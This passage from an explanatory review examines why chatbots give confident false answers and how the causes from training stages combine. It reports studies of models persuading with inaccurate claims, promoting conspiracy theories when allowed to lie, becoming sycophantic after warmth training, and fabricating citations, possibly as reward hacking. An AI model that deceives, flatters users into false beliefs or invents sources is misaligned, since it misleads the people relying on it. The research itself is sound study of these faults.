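| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama 3.1) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information | −0.73 | −2.51 |

The second and fourth changes in persuasion are small enough to be due to chance. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the models more accurate, so training on human reactions doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were also more persuasive and more accurate.

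In the last row, making up information produced more errors but no more persuasion, which suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference. People seem to be persuaded by a large number of claims, and a model that keeps adding claims may run out of facts it can state reliably. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, were inaccurate. An average conversation had 0.9 inaccurate claims.

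Unlike an ordinary assistant answering a question about knuckle-cracking, these models had instructions to persuade, and some had extra training or selection for it. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o comes closest to ordinary training, because they differ only in the post-training that OpenAI gave them for general use. But outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, so the loss of accuracy may have had nothing to do with human preferences. Both versions were also arguing a side.

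Accuracy seems to matter more when models argue about conspiracy theories, which have fewer true facts in their favour than political positions usually do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When the prompts allowed lying, models could substantially raise or lower average belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. When the researchers told the models to use only accurate information, arguments for the conspiracies became far less effective, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to make them.

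Participants also rated the models that promoted a conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than those that debunked one, and afterwards reported more trust in AI. If raters judged answers the same way, preference training could favour the misleading models. But nobody trained a model on these ratings, and participants may have liked the misleading models partly because they didn't contradict them.

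### What makes readers trust an error

Readers can also put too much trust in answers that aren't meant to persuade them. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, found that people trusted longer explanations more than they should have. Training that rewards answers people trust could make this worse by favouring longer ones.

A conversational manner has a similar effect, according to a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The chatty style weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar suggests that an answer addressed to a user's particular question also seems tailored to it. Developers have good reasons to train chatbots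 to converse this way, but the style can raise trust in a wrong answer even without emphatic wording.

Liao and Sundar found that tools for checking an answer can make users more sceptical. That would lower f, the share of wrong answers that people accept, but users who doubt everything will also reject more right answers. A checking tool has to help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as the full passage did for the reward model in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment.

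## Whether the causes compound, and how researchers separate them

The five explanations form a single argument that each stage of making a chatbot adds to the harm done by the one before. In the birthday example, the training text doesn't give Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. When the model reaches the point where a date belongs, attention passes on whatever the model associates with the name, or with birthdays in general. Instruction tuning has trained the model to answer questions, so it writes a date. Preference training has rewarded plain statements, so the date comes without a hedge and perhaps with a high probability. For the knuckle myth, the chain starts with a falsehood in the training text instead of a gap.

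Researchers usually argue for only part of this causal chain. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors begin in pretraining and survive later training because tests reward guessing. This could be true even if the later stages left the errors unchanged. Huang and colleagues, who counted high-confidence errors after each stage, go further. They blame DPO's unlimited margins "interacting with" people's preference for assertive answers. But their experiments capped the margins without varying how assertive the preferred answers were, so they tested only one side of that interaction.

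For a missing fact, the chain amounts to a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{confident error}) = P(\text{fact missing})\times P(\text{answers}\mid\text{missing})\times P(\text{confident}\mid\text{answers, missing})$$

Suppose the model lacks 20% of the facts people ask about, answers 90% of those questions anyway, and is confident in half of those answers. If all of those confident answers are wrong, the model makes confident errors on 9% of all questions. Halving any one factor would halve the total, and reducing any one to zero would eliminate these errors. A developer could therefore work on whichever factor is easiest to reduce, without having to identify one "real" cause.

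This argument requires three things to be true. First, the model must lack the fact or have learned a false one. Second, it must answer when it could have abstained. A base model will also write a date for a person it has no information about, so instruction tuning may only fail to remove an existing habit. Third, the later rise in confidence must affect these wrong answers, not just the right ones. Attention has no factor of its own in the formula. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, which has no attention, and found that Mamba was just as bad at recalling rare facts, so attention may not be a necessary cause.

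### Adding and multiplying

"Compounding" can mean that causes add up or that one makes another worse. The second is an interaction, in which the size of one cause's effect depends on whether the other is present. Suppose a model gives confident false answers to 2% of questions when neither of two causes is present, 6% with only the first and 8% with only the second. If the effects add, both causes together give 2 + 4 + 6 = 12%, because the first adds 4 percentage points and the second adds 6. If the effects multiply, both together give 2 × 3 × 4 = 24%, because the first triples the error rate and the second quadruples it.

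Whether 24% counts as an interaction depends on the scale, so researchers can agree on the error rates and still disagree about whether two causes interact. The causes interact when effects are measured in percentage points, because the combination is 12 points worse than the sum, but not when they are measured as multiples, because each cause multiplies the error rate by the same factor with or without the other. Logistic regression, a common method in these studies, uses a third scale, the odds (the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error). On that scale, there would be no interaction if the combination gave about 21%.

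A sequence of checkpoints can't show whether the effects of instruction tuning and preference training compound, on any scale, because it leaves out one of the four combinations, preference training without instruction tuning. Suppose the error rate is 2% in the base model, 6% after instruction tuning and 12% after preference training is added. If preference training alone would have given 8%, the effects add. If it would have given 4%, they multiply. The checkpoints have the same error rates in both cases. The Tülu 3 series also lacks a model with preference training alone.

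Huang and colleagues' comparison of chat templates with model weights also omits the base model with the chat template. Based on the other three counts for Mistral-7B, this combination would make about 829 high-confidence errors if the effects of the template and the weights add, and about 119 if they multiply. Testing it would take little effort, although a base model may respond oddly to a format it was never trained on.

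### Six ways to isolate a cause

Researchers have used six main designs to separate the causes.

| Design | What stays fixed | What it can show | Usual confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint ladder | Original base model and questions | How errors change after each stage | Each stage inherits the effects of earlier ones, and the answer format changes too |
| Component swap | Training text and approximate size | Whether errors depend on a part such as attention | The models differ in other parts and settings |
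| Controlled new facts | Base model and number of tuning examples | Whether learning new facts causes errors | New facts may also resemble old ones or take longer to learn |
| Prompt change | All of the model's weights | Whether a request or a false statement triggers errors | The prompt also changes the length of the answer or what the user seems to want |
| Activation patching | Weights and prompt | Whether activity in one part can change the answer | The inserted activity may never occur naturally |
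| Regression on preference data | Other measured features of the answers, by statistical adjustment | Which features go with raters' choices | Features nobody measured, such as whether the answer was right |

Activation patching means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another, as Karim and colleagues did with their fruit puzzles. Sharma and colleagues used the regression design to analyze 15,000 preference pairs, and Gekhman and colleagues' tuning experiment is the template for studies that use controlled new facts.

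Each design changes one thing at a time. To measure how two causes interact, researchers have to test the model with neither, with each alone and with both. Few have done so, and most of those have combined a kind of training with a kind of prompt, because writing a new prompt costs far less than training a new model.

### New facts and attention to names

Dang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence linking instruction tuning with attention. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, contains 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They continued pretraining a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on biographies of 2,000 of these people to teach it those facts. They then used questions about half of the 2,000 for tuning and questions about the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people were left out of the pretraining, so facts about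 them were new to the model when tuning began.

Dang and colleagues tuned one copy of the model only on questions about known people. For each of four other copies, they replaced the questions of one kind, such as birth years, with questions about unknown people. The table shows accuracy on the test people, whose biographies were in the model's training text.

| Kind of question | Accuracy when all tuning facts were known (%) | Accuracy when this kind was unknown (%) |
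|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 |
| Death year | 65.0 | 32.2 |
| Degree subject | 51.9 | 24.4 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 |

Accuracy fell by more than half on the affected kind, but by only about 1.5 points on average on the other three. On real questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

The harm spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. The researchers also trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether somebody's birth year is an odd number, and tested them on variants. Performance dropped by 16.61% when the variant used similar words but meant something else (whether the year is even), and by 6.65% when it kept the meaning but used different words. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that city-like names damage a model's recall of real cities,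 while random codes hardly affect it.

Dang and colleagues measured how much attention the model gave to the person's name just before it wrote the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. The more unknown facts the tuning set contained, the less attention the name received and the more errors the model made. They argue that a model that attends less to the name relies more on the surrounding words, and so gives an answer that fits the question but is wrong for that person.

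Two experiments went beyond this correlation. The first added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers during tuning. Accuracy recovered substantially on the affected kind of question and on the Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to names fell even further than it had without the penalty. If reduced attention to names caused the errors, accuracy should have fallen too. The penalty probably helped in some other way, for instance by limiting how far tuning could change the model. It also lowered accuracy by 3.67% when all the tuning facts were known.

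In the second experiment, called KnownPatch, the researchers tuned a model on unknown facts and then on a small amount of known material. When the known material made up 20% of the tuning set, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model tuned entirely on known facts, and attention to names recovered. Even 5% helped considerably. A model trained on the same examples in random order did worse, so the order mattered. The method also helped with kinds of questions that the known material didn't cover, which suggests it does more than reinforce particular facts. But a final round of training changes every part of the model, so the recovery in attention may not have caused the recovery in accuracy.

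Kaplan and colleagues, also using Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained only the feed-forward parts and froze attention's weights. The model learned 94.1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones ended at 78.2%. Training every part gave almost the same figures, 94.6% and 78.0%, so the damage doesn't require any change to attention's own weights. The attention pattern may still have shifted, because the feed-forward parts alter the numbers from which attention computes its queries and keys. Dang and colleagues have shown that weaker attention to names is a sign of this damage, but they haven't shown that it is the cause.

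Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places is also one of the few to vary two training factors in combination, the number of new facts and how much their names resemble real ones. Increasing the number of new facts from 10,000 to a million made the loss of accuracy nearly four times as large for city-like names, but less than twice as large for random codes. The two factors interact whether the increase in the loss is measured in percentage points or as a multiple, and this is the clearest case of compounding in this research. Both factors belong to instruction tuning, though the resemblance between names depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

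### Competing associations

The first two links of the chain concern how often the text mentions something and what the model then retrieves. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the first affects the second. The researchers invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in one, then continued training three models while varying how much more often one shared fact appeared with one person than with the other. In every model, the more lopsided the exposure, the more that fact pulled later answers towards the person it had appeared with more often. On the researchers' measure, the shift rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2.

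Tong and colleagues also looked for interactions within a single prompt. They took questions about which of two scientists fits a description, neutralised every combination of the key phrases, and measured how the model's preference changed. In wrong answers, 19.3% of the pairs of phrases pushed the model towards different scientists, compared with 13.7% in right answers. Some of the effect appeared only when three or more phrases occurred together. The difference between right and wrong answers is modest, and most pairs fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined. Still, the effects of associations evidently don't simply add together, so a model's response to a whole question can be hard to predict from its response to the parts.

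### Asking for citations

The largest crossed experiment concerns made-up references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models from three series, each consisting of a base model and three later versions. Every model answered every question under four prompts, including a neutral one and one asking for at least two citations. Naboulsi registered the predictions and statistical tests before querying any model, which prevents a researcher from picking whichever comparison comes out best. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

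| Models | Neutral question (%) | Question asking for citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Post-trained | 34.2 | 73.7 |

The request for citations lowered fabrication in the base models by 8.3 points. If the effects simply added, fabrication in the post-trained models should have dropped to about 26%, but it rose to 74%, an interaction of nearly 48 points. A request for a long answer that didn't mention sources produced far less fabrication than the request for citations (45% against 74% in post-trained models), so answer length doesn't explain the result.

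A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions. A model can't invent a reference if it gives none, and only 5.3% of the answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from the finished chatbot. When Naboulsi took the number of citations into account, the interaction's odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no interaction, fell from about 102 to 9.5. With three more models in the study, the same adjustment lowered it from 6.8 to 2.3. One of the three was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, that fabricated more when asked for citations, just as the post-trained models did. Much of the harm thus seems to arise because tuning makes a model supply the citations a user asks for, which it can't do reliably.

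Naboulsi's second crossing is a better test of the compounding argument. If post-training does most harm where knowledge is missing, fabrication should rise fastest on questions about obscure works. Fabrication on these questions rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished ones, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works, and the interaction was too small to distinguish from chance. With fifteen models, the estimated interaction was slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

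This is evidence against a strong form of compounding, but it is not decisive. The first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and the second had 83%. Naboulsi also judged a work's obscurity by how often others had cited it, but a small model may be unable to give an exact reference even for a famous paper. The labels were also imperfect, because the first automatic check matched a human's judgment on only 46% of a sample, and a language model with web search had to re-examine most of the citations. Without a further correction to these labels, the interaction with the citation request would be 33.5 points instead of 47.8.

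Most of the rise had happened by the end of SFT. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after SFT as in the base models, and 17 times as high after DPO, with no further increase in the finished models. Naboulsi set out to test whether fabrication is a way of gaming the reward and concludes that it is "possibly, but not proven", because the experiment never changed a reward.

### Warmth and false beliefs

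Developers also train chatbots to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects accuracy in five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content, then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies. They compared the original and warm versions of each model on trivia, popular misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions, with and without extra remarks from the user.

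| What the user added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |

In a separate comparison, the gap was 6.8 points when the user expressed neither a false belief nor an emotion, and 12.1 points when the user expressed both. So a chatbot trained for warmth was most likely to agree that the Earth is flat when the user believed it and felt sad.

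This is an interaction in percentage points, but the original models also made more errors when the user stated a false belief. If warmth training raised every error rate by the same proportion, it would still add more percentage points when the user stated a false belief. With invented figures, a rise of a third would take errors from 21% to 28% without the belief and from 36% to 48% with it, an increase of 7 points in the first case and 12 in the second. Users would get the extra errors either way, but the distinction matters for the theory because a constant proportional effect wouldn't show that warmth has a special effect when the user is mistaken.

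Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning by itself didn't cause the warm models' extra errors. Warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They also did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on one of them. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

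The experiment can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement. The researchers' definition of a warm style included "validating language", so some of the training examples may have taught the models to affirm what users say. The team checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals, a small sample for catching such slight changes. The training was ordinary SFT, with no raters and no reward, so the result shows that a friendly style can reduce accuracy without preference training. It doesn't show whether preference training would make the loss greater.

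### Swapping models and tuning data

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared attention models with recurrent models such as Mamba, before and after instruction tuning. Over 20 tests, neither type hallucinated more overall. Tuning and larger size did less to keep the recurrent models faithful to a supplied text, which looks like an interaction between architecture and training. But these were released models that also differed in training text and tuning data, so either could be responsible.

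One of their results conflicts with the Pythia and Mamba comparison. When asked to end a well-known proverb in an unusual way, FalconMamba followed the prompt more often than Falcon, a similar model with attention (58.8 against 38.9 on a 100-point scale). Sadi and colleagues found instead that models with attention stuck to the prompt. The two tasks may measure different things, since one requires copying a statement and the other requires resisting a familiar phrase. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues also note that the older Mamba and Pythia models didn't show the contrast, and suggest that those models had too little training.

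Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, have the cleanest design for separating the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning, though they didn't apply it to facts. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared tuning data.

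This suggests that tuning mostly brings out tendencies a model already has from pretraining. The same might be true of repeating popular myths, which is also a habit of human writers. It is less likely to be true of refusals or hedges, which a model learns mainly from example replies. Nobody seems to have repeated the swap with factual questions.

### When later training offsets earlier causes

A later stage often undoes some of the harm from earlier ones, contrary to the compounding argument's assumption that every stage pushes in the same direction. In the comparison by Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, instruction tuning improved every model's score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, but did not improve any model's score on TriviaQA, an ordinary quiz. That makes sense if the base model's training text contained both the myth and its correction. Tuning can then favour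 the correction, much as Joshi and colleagues moved Alpaca towards a more truthful kind of writer. Tuning cannot bring out a fact that was missing from the training text.

For myths, the interaction can be negative, meaning that tuning weakens the effect of false training text. In an invented example, false text raises the error rate from 5% to 65% in a base model but only from 5% to 25% in a tuned one, so tuning removes two-thirds of the effect. Whether this happens depends on the tuning examples, since training models to be warmer raised errors on TruthfulQA by 8.4 points.

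Developers can also choose which parts of a model to train. When Kaplan and colleagues tuned only the attention parts on Alpaca's instructions, accuracy on known facts ended at 86.0%, compared with 82.0% for the base model and 79.5% after ordinary tuning. The replies were somewhat weaker, though, and a judge preferred them to a reference answer 47.2% of the time rather than the 50.5% seen with ordinary tuning.

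The effect of preference training varies in the same way. In Yao and colleagues' study, DPO made the Tülu 3 models less likely to drop a right answer under pressure and the OLMo 2 models more likely to. Huang and colleagues designed their ceiling on DPO margins as an offset, and they tested training with and without it from two starting models. After one pass over the preference pairs, the ceiling prevented 62 high-confidence errors (5.3%) when training started from Mistral's SFT version and 39 (2.4%) when it started from the chat model. Both effects are too small to show much about whether the ceiling and the starting model interact. The ceiling had most of its effect over many passes, but they reported those runs from only one of the two starting models.

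Later training stages can worsen or reduce earlier faults, depending on which examples developers use, the order they use them in, and whether the model has a better answer to give instead.

### Pairs that nobody has crossed

Several of the most important combinations seem to be untested. One is false training text combined with preference training. Tian and Rizoiu planted false claims in training text, and many others have studied preference training, but nobody has planted a falsehood and then compared raters who believe it with raters who don't. The knuckle myth is a natural test case, because the people who repeat it online could also be raters.

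Another untested combination is instruction tuning on unknown facts followed by preference training. Gekhman and colleagues stopped after supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues started from models without having controlled which facts were used to tune them. Kang and colleagues came closest by varying the reward for guessing on unfamiliar questions, but they based the reward on known answers rather than people's preferences.

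Almost none of the experiments that combine these causes vary attention. To do so, researchers would need models with and without attention that had the same training text and the same later training, and the released models don't allow that comparison. An easier option is to intervene on the same model components at each stage of training. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that adjusting just ten components made instruction-tuned models' stated confidence noticeably better calibrated, and it suggests comparing base, SFT and RLHF versions next. That comparison could show whether post-training creates these components or only strengthens them.

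Work on missing facts has gone a little further. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) varied both the share of facts that appear only once and how heavily training weighted some examples. However, it used a very small model, and the weighting only loosely resembles a real stage of post-training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) offers a useful measure of the outcome. For birthdays a model has never read, the lowest expected penalty is ln 365, or about 5.9. A higher penalty means the model puts too much probability on wrong dates.

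With that measure, four small models would be enough for a first test of the chain's last two links. Researchers would pretrain all four on the same invented biographies, then tune two on people from those biographies and two on people absent from them. One model from each pair would then go through preference training. If preference training raised the penalty about equally in both pairs, its effect would add to that of tuning. If it raised the penalty mainly in the pair tuned on unfamiliar people, that tuning would have increased its effect, as the compounding argument requires. Testing every combination of all five causes would take 32 models, or 96 with three random seeds each, which may be why researchers have so far combined them only two at a time.
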